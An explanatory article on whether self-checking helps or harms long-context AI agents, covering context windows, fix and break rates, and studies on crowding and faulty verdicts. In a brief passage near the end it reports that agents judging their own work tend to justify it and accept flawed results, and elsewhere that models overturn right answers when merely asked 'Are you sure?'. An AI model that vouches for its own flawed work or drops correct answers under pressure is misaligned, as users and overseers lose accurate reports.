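# When fact-checking lowers the quality of the answer it checks in long-context AI agents

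## How an agent checks its work and what checking adds to its context

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as a web search or a command on a computer, reads the result and chooses again, until it gives an answer. People use agents to research questions on the web, repair software and carry out long jobs at a command line. Language models make mistakes, so agents also check their work by looking up a claim a second time, running a program to see whether it works, or rereading a draft for errors. Checking often improves the answer, but even careful checking can make a good answer worse, because each check can reach a wrong verdict and adds text to the model's context, the limited amount of text it can use when writing the answer.

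### Tokens, the context window and the agent loop

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single characters. On average a token is somewhat shorter than an English word, and *MTA-Agent* (2026), which describes a search agent, estimates token counts by dividing the number of characters by four. The actual ratio varies a lot with the text. In an example from *CASHEWS* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious software, "Hello World" takes two tokens, while the shorter string "_0x50e6" takes six. Agents read a lot of code, links and log files, so their contexts fill faster than a word count would suggest.

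The context is all the text the model can read when it produces its next token, and the context window is the largest context the model accepts. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* lists windows of 200,000 tokens for some Claude models and a million for the newer ones. The window has to hold the model's output as well as its input, as OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* points out, so the more the agent has read, the less room is left for its answer.

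The model keeps no memory between steps, so the software around it supplies the whole history each time. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) represents that history as a sequence of turns. Each turn is a triple (r, a, o) of the model's reasoning, its action, and the observation, which is the tool output. At each turn, the model reads the instructions, the user's request and every earlier triple, then writes a new r and a. The tool returns o, and the software appends all three to the context. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of a tool request. The context only grows unless some routine deletes or summarizes old material, which developers call context management. Tool output accounts for most of the growth, about 84% of an average turn in the coding agent that Lindenbauer and colleagues measured, and the operator pays for the model to reread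 it.

### One question, followed through a run

Suppose a user asks an agent when the last resident keeper left the lighthouses on one coast, how many keepers there were in 1950, and why they left. The agent searches, reads six web pages and writes a draft with a date, a number and a cause. It then looks up each of the three again and rewrites the draft. The token counts below are illustrative, but the page sizes follow Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, which gives about 2,500 tokens for an average web page, 25,000 for a long documentation page and 125,000 for a research paper in PDF.

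| Step | Tokens added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, tool descriptions and the question | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Two searches and six average pages, with the reasoning between them | 20,000 | 23,000 |
| Draft | 1,000 | 24,000 |
| Check of the date: a search, one average page, a verdict | 4,500 | 28,500 |
| Check of the number: a search, two average pages, a verdict | 7,000 | 35,500 |
| Check of the cause: a search, one long page, a verdict | 27,000 | 62,500 |
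| Revision | 1,000 | 63,500 |

When the model starts the revision, its context contains 62,500 tokens. The checking record, which is the reasoning and tool output from the three checks, takes up 38,500 of them, or 62%. The draft takes up 1,000. Most of the record comes from one long page returned by the check of the cause. If that check had returned a page of average length, the record would have been 16,000 tokens out of 40,000. The size of the record therefore depends less on how many claims the agent checks than on how much text the tools return.

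The amount of text a web fetch returns varies a lot. The web pages used in *An Index-based Approach for Efficient and Effective Web Content Extraction* (2025) averaged more than 70,000 tokens as raw HTML and nearly 8,000 after conversion to a plain-text format. A fetch can also add text beyond the page itself. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), commercial search agents opened a 4-kilobyte page. OpenAI's system reported input about nine times the page's estimated length, most of it search and tool text, and Anthropic's and xAI's systems reported about four times.

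The lighthouse run is small compared with published examples. *Memento* (2025) reports 26,000 input tokens per task at the easiest level of GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, and 121,000 at the hardest, based on a sample of ten tasks per level. *REDSearcher* (2026) reports that its search agent makes 90 to 100 tool calls per question.

Three benchmarks are common in research on these agents. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web (*BrowseComp-Plus*, 2025). SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which the agent must fix a fault in real software. Terminal-Bench has tasks that the agent must complete by typing commands in a terminal. Runs on such tasks get long. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that BrowseComp runs can take hundreds of tool calls per question, and cites an average of 154 turns per problem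 for one coding model on a software-repair benchmark.

The lighthouse run would fit fifteen times in a million-token window, but it would overflow a window of 32,768 tokens, the limit in *Dr.Credit* (2026), during the second fact-check. Systems with small windows limit tool output for this reason. *Dr.Credit* caps each search response at 4,096 tokens and has another model condense each page to at most 2,048. The final report must fit in the rest of the window. Even with these caps, three fact-checks of one search and one page each could take 18,432 tokens, more than half the window.

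### Four kinds of check and what each leaves behind

All three checks in the lighthouse run were look-ups, in which the agent compares a claim with an outside source. *REDSearcher* describes its agent doing this before it commits to an answer. A look-up adds a query, a list of results, the text of one or more pages and the model's verdict to the context. This is usually more text than any other kind of check adds, but it includes evidence the model did not have.

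Testing works well for checking software and calculations. The agent runs its program and reads the output, which may be one line reporting a pass or, as Lindenbauer and colleagues note of long test logs, thousands of tokens. The test itself can be wrong, since a person or a model has to write it. In one case in *ExeCRE* (2026), a study of programs that models correct after testing, the first solution to a programming puzzle passed both the public and the hidden tests but failed tests that a model had generated from an unreliable reference program.

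An agent can also reread its own reasoning without any new evidence. In the experiments in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), the model receives the original question, its previous answer and an instruction to reconsider, then writes a second answer. This adds only more of the model's own text to the context, which in one of Zhang's runs meant at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning and a few more for the answer. Some of that text may not stay in the context. Anthropic's interface drops the model's reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, though it keeps that reasoning during a series of tool calls.

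An agent can ask a second model, or a fresh copy of the same one, to check its answer. This critic reads the question and the answer in its own context and returns only a verdict. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) allows the critic to return either "No errors found" or a list of demonstrable errors, and does not allow a new answer. Such a verdict adds a handful of tokens to the agent's context, whereas checking the cause in the lighthouse run added 27,000. But a critic given only the question and the answer doesn't have the pages the agent read, and passing them along fills the critic's context instead.

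### Three ways a check can do harm

The record of an agent's checks can weaken its draft. Agents often check while they are still researching, so the record of early checks may already be in the context when the model writes its draft, and the full record is there when it revises. Anthropic's documentation warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect known as context rot. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026) adds that the decline begins before the context reaches its limit. Li and colleagues describe a more specific mechanism, in which leftovers such as a search result the model has moved past continue to influence what it writes.

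A run can also hit the window limit, and what happens then depends on the software. Recent Claude models stop generating, and the interface reports that the window is full. *Dr.Credit* ends tool use and has the model write its report from whatever it has collected. *MTA-Agent* deletes the most recent full cycle of reasoning and tool output before the final answer. If that cycle was a check, the work is wasted because the answer cannot use the verdict. Cutting earlier steps instead may make the agent lose track of the conditions in the question, as *REDSearcher* observes. Li and colleagues describe a BrowseComp run without context management in which the agent used up its budget and gave no answer.

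Finally, a check can turn a right answer into a wrong one even without a long context. *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science questions, had five models review their own answers. The reviews made 342 answers worse and 233 better. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the main cause was that the model had identified an error that didn't exist.

### The arithmetic of fixing and breaking

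Whether a check pays comes down to how many wrong drafts it repairs and how many right ones it spoils. Let A be the share of drafts that are right. Let g be the fix rate, the share of wrong drafts that checking and revision turn into right ones, and let h be the break rate, the share of right drafts that they spoil. Then

final accuracy = A + (1 − A)g − Ah

and checking raises accuracy only if

g/h > A/(1 − A).

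*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent formula, and *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the break-even condition. Reitich stresses that the formula is bookkeeping. It holds exactly for any set of tasks whose answers someone has marked right or wrong both before and after the check, and it doesn't explain why a model changed an answer.

For illustration, assume that checking corrects 10% of wrong drafts (g = 0.10) and spoils 3% of right ones (h = 0.03). Checking then raises accuracy from 40% to 44.8% for an agent whose drafts are right 40% of the time, but lowers it from 80% to 79.6% for one whose drafts are right 80% of the time. Checking helps only when g/h, which is about 3.3 for both agents, exceeds the ratio of right drafts to wrong ones. That ratio is 0.67 for the weaker agent and 4 for the stronger one. With these values of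 g and h, the gains and losses cancel when draft accuracy is about 77%.

The minimum ratio between the share of wrong drafts a check repairs and the share of right drafts it breaks rises steeply as draft accuracy approaches 1. Reitich calculates that this ratio must exceed 3 at a draft accuracy of 0.75 and 19 at 0.95. At 0.95, a check that breaks more than one in nineteen right drafts does net harm even if it repairs every wrong one.

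When a model is usually right, avoiding changes to its right answers matters more than correcting its wrong ones. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Zhang found that Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers on a second pass but changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Because 89% of its first answers were right, it spoiled more answers than it corrected, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points. Olmo-3.1-32B corrected only 20.7% of its wrong answers but spoiled just 1.4% of its right ones, and its accuracy rose by 1.7 points.

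The formula does not yet include any harm the checking record does to the draft. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the record of checks made during the research first lowers the draft's accuracy by 0.03, while g and h stay the same.

| Draft accuracy without any checks | After checking, if the record does no harm | After checking, if the record first costs the draft 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.448 | 0.422 |
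| 0.80 | 0.796 | 0.770 |

The weaker agent still comes out ahead, but with less than half the gain. The record would have to lower its draft's score by about 0.055 to cancel the gain entirely. For the stronger agent, a trivial loss becomes a real one that is easy to miss. An experimenter who compared this agent's draft with its revision in the same run would see 0.77 for both and conclude that checking had made no difference. The 0.03 loss shows up only in comparison with a separate run in which the agent made no checks.

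g and h are not fixed properties of a model either. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) tested older models. The most accurate one was right 94% of the time and repaired 16.7% of its errors, while two weaker models repaired 26.8% and 29.1%. If that pattern is general, strong agents face a higher bar and also have a lower fix rate. The text in the context changes the rates too. Reitich had a model revise 357 short programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When Reitich added material that another model had produced and kept everything else the same, it broke 100. Extra text can therefore lower the quality of the answer by raising the break rate as well as by making the draft worse. The higher break rate alone doesn't show whether the added text distracted the model or misled it.

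## Three explanations for a checked answer coming out worse

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why checking can make an answer worse. The crowding explanation is that the record of the check takes room or attention from the task, so shortening the context should help. The faulty-check explanation is that wrong verdicts and damaging revisions cause the harm, which a shorter context would not fix. The net-benefit explanation is that checks with sound feedback help overall, and the main fault of current agents is that they check badly.

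All three explanations can be true at once, and some researchers accept more than one. But they lead to different advice: keep the checking record short, protect the draft from needless changes, or get better evidence for each verdict. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that agents running on ten different models almost always checked a finished solution, even though they weren't told to.

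### Crowding

On the crowding explanation, every token in a checking record does some harm, even when the verdict is right. In the lighthouse run, the check of the cause added 27,000 tokens. If it only confirmed the draft, the agent would have begun its revision with nothing to correct and a context about three-quarters longer than before. Crowding could then make the final answer worse on the date or the number of keepers, which that check didn't cover. Neither of the other explanations predicts harm from a correct verdict that calls for no change.

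The best-known supporting observation comes from *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a paper by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It reports that the company's model "frequently engages in redundant self-verification" and so produces very long runs. These often exceeded the model's 128,000-token context window, especially on the GitHub and Playwright tasks in MCP-Mark, a benchmark in which agents operate real software. GitHub hosts software projects, and Playwright controls a web browser. The paper concludes that the overruns lowered the model's score. The model solved 38.0% of MCP-Mark tasks, compared with 50.9% for GPT-5 and 24.4% for the next-best open model. Without extended reasoning, it solved only 26.5%, so extended reasoning raised the score overall on this benchmark, even with the redundant checks.

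DeepSeek's researchers did not support this conclusion with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and measures the effect. They could have run the same tasks with repeated checks suppressed, or with a larger context window. They also did not report what share of MCP-Mark runs overflowed the window or how they decided that a check was redundant.

Impressions of what agents do "frequently" can be misleading, because a few very long runs can dominate the total. In one group of 75 failed runs in *AlphaDiana* (2026), a study of how agents spend their steps, tool use made up 61.0% of all steps, but every tool step came from a single run. The average share per run was 1.3%.

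DeepSeek's remark is also only about overflow. A run that hits the limit may fail even if the model was using its context well, so the remark is not evidence that a checking record weakens an answer written with room to spare. Work other than checking can also fill a window. *T1* (2026), a paper on training command-line agents, compares two models building an old release of the graphics program POV-Ray. The weaker model kept retrying a download that returned a web page instead of the file. It overran its window 51 times and spent 50 of its 100 turns on placeholder replies. It had also downloaded the wrong release, which it would have discovered by checking one small file. The stronger model finished in 65 turns with no overruns, and it ran the supplied test before declaring the task complete.

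DeepSeek's 2026 reports give a more favorable picture of long runs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) raised the limit for coding and search agents to 512,000 tokens and doesn't mention redundant checking in discussing their results. It doesn't report MCP-Mark scores either, so the problem may have persisted on that benchmark.

The same report compares levels of reasoning effort. The highest level, Max, includes an instruction to stress-test all logic and leave no assumption unchecked. DeepSeek also trained this mode with longer contexts and a weaker length penalty. The larger V4 model scored higher at Max than at the next level down on seven of eight agent benchmarks. On the eighth, a test of tool use, its score fell from 74.2% to 73.6%.

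*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a finer control, an effort setting from 1 to 100 that governs how much the model explores and verifies during an agent run. With a million-token window, raising the setting from 25 to 100 increased the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 82.4% to 90.6% and used roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens. Most of the gain came by a setting of 60 to 80. Going from there to 100 made agent runs 1.6 to 1.8 times longer and improved scores only marginally, so the extra effort was wasteful but not harmful on average. But the setting changes exploration and verification together, so a gain from more exploration could hide a loss from more checking.

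Redundant checking is common outside agent runs too. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) examined four reasoning models on competition math problems and found a consistently high ratio of unnecessary rechecks to necessary ones. It describes the result as wasted computation. On a long task, the same waste might push an agent past its limit, which DeepSeek's researchers believe happened to theirs.

### Faulty checks

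The faulty-check explanation comes from research on much shorter contexts. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, studied intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without outside feedback. Some earlier experiments had shown gains from revision, but they used the known correct answers, or oracle labels, to decide which answers the model should revise. The model therefore never revised a right answer, so the break rate h was zero and accuracy could not fall. Without the labels, existing techniques lowered accuracy on reasoning problems.

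Huang and colleagues raised two further objections. Self-correction did worse than simpler methods that used the same number of model responses, which suggests that some of the reported benefit came from more attempts. It also helped less when the original prompt was informative. A revision prompt with better instructions than the first can raise accuracy even if the model cannot find its own errors.

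In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) traced much of the loss to wrong verdicts. They tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four types. In Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. In graph coloring, it must color the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same color. Blocksworld is a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle in disguised wording.

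After each attempt, GPT-4 judged its own answer in a separate query. If it judged the answer wrong, the software added its criticism to a prompt containing all the earlier attempts, and GPT-4 tried again, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, the researchers replaced GPT-4's verdict with that of a sound verifier, a program that always judges answers to these puzzles correctly. They also tried the sound verifier while giving GPT-4 only the original question each time. In a separate test, they measured how often GPT-4's verdicts were wrong.

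| Puzzle | Solved in one attempt | Solved when GPT-4 checks itself | Solved when a sound verifier names the first error | Solved with a sound verifier and no history | Right answers GPT-4 rejects | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 95.8% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | 15.5% | 18.6% |
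| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 97.1% | 0.5% |

Checking its own work helped GPT-4 in Blocksworld, where it rejected the smallest share of right answers. In graph coloring, it rejected nearly all of its right answers, then produced worse ones until it ran out of rounds. The drop in Game of 24 was two problems, too few to mean much.

In these tests, the overall accuracy of GPT-4's verdicts was a poor guide to whether checking helped. GPT-4 judged 79.6% of plans correctly in Mystery Blocksworld and 71.8% in plain Blocksworld, but checking helped only in plain Blocksworld. Of the 500 Mystery plans, 397 were wrong, so a checker that rejected every plan would have been correct 79.4% of the time.

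The experiment also provides some evidence about crowding. When the researchers removed the history so that the prompt stopped growing, most of the sound verifier's benefit remained. Keeping the history and naming the first error gave better results in Game of 24 and Blocksworld, but made little difference in the other two puzzles. When the verifier listed every error instead of only the first, scores fell by two to four points in all three puzzles where the researchers tried it. Crowding could explain this drop, but so could chance, because each puzzle had only 100 problems.

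Models can also abandon right answers without any criticism. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) asked seven models 3,270 yes-or-no questions and followed each answer with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." Accuracy fell for all seven. GPT-4o overturned 11.3% of its right answers, o1-preview 13.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 58.8%. In Llama-3-8B, they also tracked how strongly each layer of the network favored the right answer over the wrong one. The pattern was much the same whether they asked "Are you sure?" or told the model it was wrong.

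To find out which text caused these reversals, Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the prompt and measured the effect on the probability of the model's answer. When a model overturned a right answer, the request to reconsider tended to have more influence than the original question. Repeating the question after the request reduced GPT-4o's break rate from 11.3% to 6.0%. The repetition makes the prompt longer, so length alone cannot explain the original harm, but competition for the model's attention could.

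The researchers also trained three of the models on ten or fewer examples of keeping a right answer. Afterwards, those models changed none of their right answers, and their second answers were more accurate overall than their first. The examples were too few and too easy to teach the models many new facts, so the training probably changed how they respond to a request to reconsider.

Losses were larger on longer tasks. In a text simulation of household chores, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 35.1% to 14.2% after it reviewed its attempts and tried again. The break rate for o1-mini was 92.3%, but it had originally completed only about 13 of the 134 tasks. The prompts for the second attempt exceeded 2,000 tokens, and in some failures the model lost track of the command format given earlier in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues call this cognitive overload. It resembles crowding, but it occurred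 in a much smaller context than agents use now.

These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and researchers disputed the negative conclusion even then. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine et al., 2024) pointed to results in which revision corrected more answers than it spoiled. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan et al., 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares correction methods across a range of models and seven sets of questions. Most of the methods raised average accuracy.

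The researchers measured fix and break rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the three hardest sets. Having the model check its answers using only its own knowledge fixed 40.8% of wrong answers and broke 7.5% of right ones. A method that looked up outside evidence fixed 47.1% and broke 4.5%. By the break-even formula, a check with the first pair of rates would help until about 84% of drafts were right, and one with the second pair until about 91%.

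Some of the improvement in CorrectBench may come from weak starting points, as Huang and colleagues had warned. The largest gains were on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that normally offer four choices. First attempts averaged 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, one of the better checking methods raised accuracy by 5.8 points, but just asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it by 5.5. Some reasoning models gained little from any added correction, which Tie and colleagues attribute to the checking these models already do as they reason.

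Unlike crowding, a wrong verdict can harm the answer in a context of any size. Suppose the lighthouse agent finds a page that gives the number of keepers in 1960 and uses it to "correct" a figure that was right for 1950. A correct verdict would prevent this error even with the same amount of text in the context, but a larger window would not.

### Net benefit

Those who favor the net-benefit explanation can accept most of this evidence. They argue that a model rereading its answer has only the knowledge that produced it, while a failed test or an archive's staff list can give it new information. As the verdicts get closer to being sound, the break rate approaches zero, and a check that almost never spoils a right answer needs only a low fix rate to improve answers on balance.

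The sound-verifier results in Stechly's experiment support this view. The same model attempted the same puzzles, and better verdicts turned a loss into a gain. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the research in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and similarly concluded that self-correction works in tasks with reliable external feedback, and that large-scale fine-tuning can also make it work.

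CorrectBench tested Reflexion, a method in which a model comments on its own attempts and tries again, with and without external tools. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, average accuracy was 80.8% without any correction, 69.5% with the tool-free version and 88.0% with tools. On math problems, the version with tools used more tokens, about 1,700 compared with 1,500. More text therefore accompanied better answers, although crowding might not show up in contexts this short. The tool-free version also had inconsistent results on math problems, lowering average accuracy in the main comparison but beating the baseline in a separate test on 150 of them.

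Software that searches for better agent designs has also favored checks against evidence. For one benchmark, the search in *Vestrum* (2026) kept a check that compares each entry in the agent's notebook with its sources. Elsewhere it dropped several checks in which the agent graded its own work. One of these improved two tasks but caused new failures, and another made no difference. These results are not a controlled comparison of the two kinds of check, because the search dropped at least one candidate when the design changed, without retesting it.

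Another argument for checking is that judging an answer may be easier than producing it. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes using this idea in training. It reports that having the model evaluate its own attempts when its progress stalled sped up learning and improved its answers. This shows that practice in checking can be useful during training, but it doesn't show that checks help during a run.

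Stechly and colleagues doubt the general argument. How hard a problem is for a conventional program may have little to do with how hard it is for a language model, especially if the model works by something like approximate recall. A short program can check a graph coloring by looking at each link in turn, but GPT-4 rejected 95.8% of correct colorings.

The net-benefit explanation is harder to apply where no sound verifier exists. A web page, for example, may be out of date or describe a different stretch of coast. Look-ups also add a lot of text, so the checks that bring in the most new information may also crowd the context most.

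Both the net-benefit and faulty-check explanations imply that better verdicts would reduce the harm. The net-benefit explanation also predicts that an agent barred from checking against tests and good sources would do worse overall, even though it would regain the context space its checks had taken up. The faulty-check explanation is compatible with advising an agent to stop checking if its drafts are already very accurate.

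Developers can try to improve checking while limiting the growth of the context. *Sage-A1.5* (2026) trains its model to recognize when a check is needed and to act on what it finds. It also describes a plan to use these checks as natural points for reorganizing the history of the run, so that the context doesn't grow too large.

### Where the explanations disagree

Everyone agrees that overflowing the context window is harmful. The dispute is over whether length also does harm when the record fits. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that its models retrieved information reliably from contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and less reliably from longer ones. The whole lighthouse run is about half that limit, so it falls within the reliable range. But retrieving a passage is a narrower task than writing an answer from many sources, and a model could retrieve well and still struggle to write the answer. A direct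 test would add text as long as a checking record but with no verdict in it, and see whether the answer got worse.

Removing the record is one way to test for crowding, but the results can be hard to interpret. *DeepSeek-V3.2* scored much higher on BrowseComp when its software cleared old material from the context, but this also gave the agent room for more searches. Moving a check into a separate context also changes more than the amount of text. *DeepPresenter* (2026), which describes an agent that makes slide presentations, uses a critic with its own context when generating training examples. It argues that an agent judging its work from within the same run tends to justify what it has done and accept flawed results, which is a separate problem from crowding. If a separate critic improves the answer, the cause could be less crowding or a more independent verdict.

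A single accuracy figure is not enough to judge a checker's verdicts, because the two kinds of error have different effects. When a check accepts a wrong draft, the error survives and the agent has wasted the tokens it used on the check. When it rejects a right draft, the agent may replace a good answer with a bad one. In graph coloring, GPT-4 rejected right answers far more often than it accepted wrong ones, while DeepPresenter's developers worry about wrong drafts being accepted. The number of checks doesn't reveal much either. *AlphaDiana* found several checks in a row in both successful and failed runs of the same agent, and concludes that it is necessary to look at what each check found and how the model used the result.

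Revision can make an answer worse even when the verdict is correct. In a simulated household task studied by Zhang and colleagues, a model first succeeded in putting two pillows on a sofa by carrying them one at a time. On its second attempt, it tried to save effort by picking up both together, which the simulation didn't allow, and it failed. The damage can be harder to see in a longer answer. The lighthouse agent might correct the date but omit the reason the keepers left when it rewrites the paragraph. A benchmark that grades only the date would count this as a successful correction.

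The explanations also lead to different predictions about how penalizing long runs affects quality. A length penalty could improve answers as well as save money if most checks are redundant and crowd the context, but it could discourage useful checks if agents need more evidence. DeepSeek trained *DeepSeek-V3.2* with both an outcome reward and a length penalty, and the model still checked too much on MCP-Mark, whose tools it had not encountered in that training. A length penalty is the same for a useless check as for a decisive one of equal length, so whether a model learns to keep the decisive ones depends on how often checking corrected a wrong answer during training.

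## Whether a longer context lowers quality by itself

Long runs often go badly, but their length may not be the cause. In the lighthouse run, the three checks added 38,500 tokens before the revision. They also brought in pages on the same subject that didn't answer the question, put more text between the user's instructions and the revision, and gave the agent more steps where it could make a mistake. Any of these changes could lower quality, but only the added tokens are purely a matter of length.

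Extra tokens could do harm even if they were blank. A language model chooses its next token by weighing the tokens already in its context, a process called attention, and a longer context gives it more to weigh. Distracting text does harm because it resembles the evidence, as a page about lighthouse keepers on a neighboring coast would. Distance also matters if instructions have less effect the further back they are. The lighthouse user asked for a date, a number and a cause, and the agent might leave one out after 60,000 tokens of other text.

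The number of dependent steps would matter even if a model handled long contexts perfectly. If a task needs H steps in a row to go right, and each goes right independently with probability r, the chance of success is r^H. With r = 0.99, that is 82% for twenty steps and 37% for a hundred. A check adds to these steps only if the answer comes to depend on it. If the agent makes a mistake in a search while checking a date but leaves the draft alone, the answer is no worse.

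### Adding length and little else

Du, Tian and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of input length in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025). They took short problems, split each into its evidence and its question, and put filler between the two. The problems came from GSM8K, the multiple-choice exam set MMLU, the short programming tasks in HumanEval, and an exercise in adding up three of 50 listed numbers. They tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three closed ones: GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.0. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the inputs grew, even though they stayed well within the models' context windows.

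To test whether accuracy fell because the models couldn't find the evidence in a long input, the researchers asked the two open models to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any difference as a failure. With MMLU problems stretched to 30,000 tokens, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 correctly, about as many as with the short versions, but its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24.2%. The researchers didn't run this test on the closed models, which sometimes refused to recite from a long input. The models recited the evidence and solved the problems in separate runs, so the test shows that a model could find the evidence, but not that it did so while solving the problem.

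The first filler was a collection of essays, which might have distracted the models, so the researchers replaced it with blank space. The losses were generally smaller, but at 30,000 blank tokens both open models still lost at least 7% on every task, and Llama lost 48% on the addition exercise.

Two further controls addressed the distance between the evidence and the question. In one, the researchers put all the blank space first and the evidence immediately before the question. Llama still lost up to 20% and Mistral up to 17%. In the other, they left the evidence at the start but masked the filler, so the model could attend only to the text of the short problem, with a gap between the evidence and the question.

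| Task | Llama, no gap | Llama, gap of 30,000 tokens | Mistral, no gap | Mistral, gap of 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| GSM8K | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| MMLU | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| HumanEval | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Du and colleagues treat all of these losses as effects of length, but the two controls measure different things. Masking leaves the model no extra tokens to read, so the loss must come from the distance between evidence and question. Moving the evidence next to the question removes that distance, so the loss must come from the blank tokens or from how late in the input the problem appears. In these two small models, performance fell under both controls. The masked results may overstate the effect of distance, because a model that never saw such a gap in training might handle it badly.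 On HumanEval, Llama lost 50 points with masked filler and only 19.4 with visible blank space.

The closed models' scores mostly fell much less. With 30,000 blank tokens between evidence and question, GPT-4o lost nothing on the addition exercise, 1.0 point on MMLU, 3.1 on HumanEval and 7.0 on GSM8K. Gemini gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. It lost 11.0 points on HumanEval with 7,500 blank tokens but only 1.8 with 30,000, which is hard to explain by length. Claude was the exception, losing 67.6 points on MMLU but only 6.0 on GSM8K. The paper's figures for Claude need some caution, since those for the addition exercise and HumanEval are identical at every length, probably because of a copying error.

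In the earlier illustration of an agent whose drafts were right 40% of the time, a loss of about 5.5 points was enough to cancel everything the agent gained from checking. Adding blank space to the context caused a larger loss than that for GPT-4o on GSM8K.

Du and colleagues also tested a remedy. The model first recites the relevant evidence from the long input, then answers from a new, short prompt that contains only that evidence and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler in the input, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. Some of the benefit is unrelated to length, because the same procedure raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% without filler. GPT-4o gained at most about four points on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a long-context benchmark.

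The lighthouse agent could use the same method by copying out the sentences that support its date, number and cause, then writing the answer from those sentences alone, though it would lose anything it failed to copy. The researchers acknowledge that the method depends on accurate retrieval, and that the open models did worse with it on RULER because they recited the wrong material.

### Text that resembles the evidence

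A checking record contains text related to the claim being checked, rather than blank space. If an agent searches for the number of lighthouse keepers in 1950, most of the results are about lighthouse keepers. An earlier study, *Context Rot* (2025), gives some idea of how much this matters. Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, on simple tasks whose difficulty stayed the same as the input grew. Performance fell with input length in all of its experiments.

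In the main set of experiments, the researchers hid one sentence in a collection of essays or scientific papers and asked a question that the sentence answered. They varied the length of the input and tried 11 positions for the sentence. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster when the question resembled the sentence less, but the sentence's position made no notable difference. When the input was short, the models could answer even the questions that didn't closely resemble the sentence, so those questions weren't too hard in themselves.

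The researchers then added distractors, sentences on the same topic that didn't answer the question. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. One distractor gave the best advice from a college professor, and another gave the worst advice from a classmate. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the input got longer. Some distractors lowered accuracy more than others. With several distractors present, Claude models tended to answer that they couldn't find the information, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

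Distraction and length therefore increased each other's harm in these models. A page that gives the number of keepers in 1960 might do little harm in a context of 5,000 tokens but more in one of 60,000. This is still crowding, since the page can do harm without causing a wrong verdict. But it suggests that the content of a checking record matters as well as its size, and that deleting one misleading page could help more than deleting a longer irrelevant one.

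### Long-context scores in 2026

Newer models are much better at finding things in long inputs. A common test is MRCR v2, in which a long conversation contains several very similar requests and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. The hardest version has eight. The following scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 come from CodingFleet, a website that compiled them from OpenAI's figures. The scores for the two later models come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026.

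| Model | 4,000–8,000 tokens | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.3% | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.1% | 81.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 100.0% | 96.3% |

The software developer Simon Willison commented that OpenAI may have overcome one of the field's continuing problems, and he seems to be right for this kind of retrieval. The improvement came quickly. According to CodingFleet, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also 2026 models, scored only 32.2% and 26.3% in the longest range. Until recently, scores also commonly fell at moderate lengths. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% on the shortest inputs but 90.0% between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, the range in which the lighthouse answer is revised.

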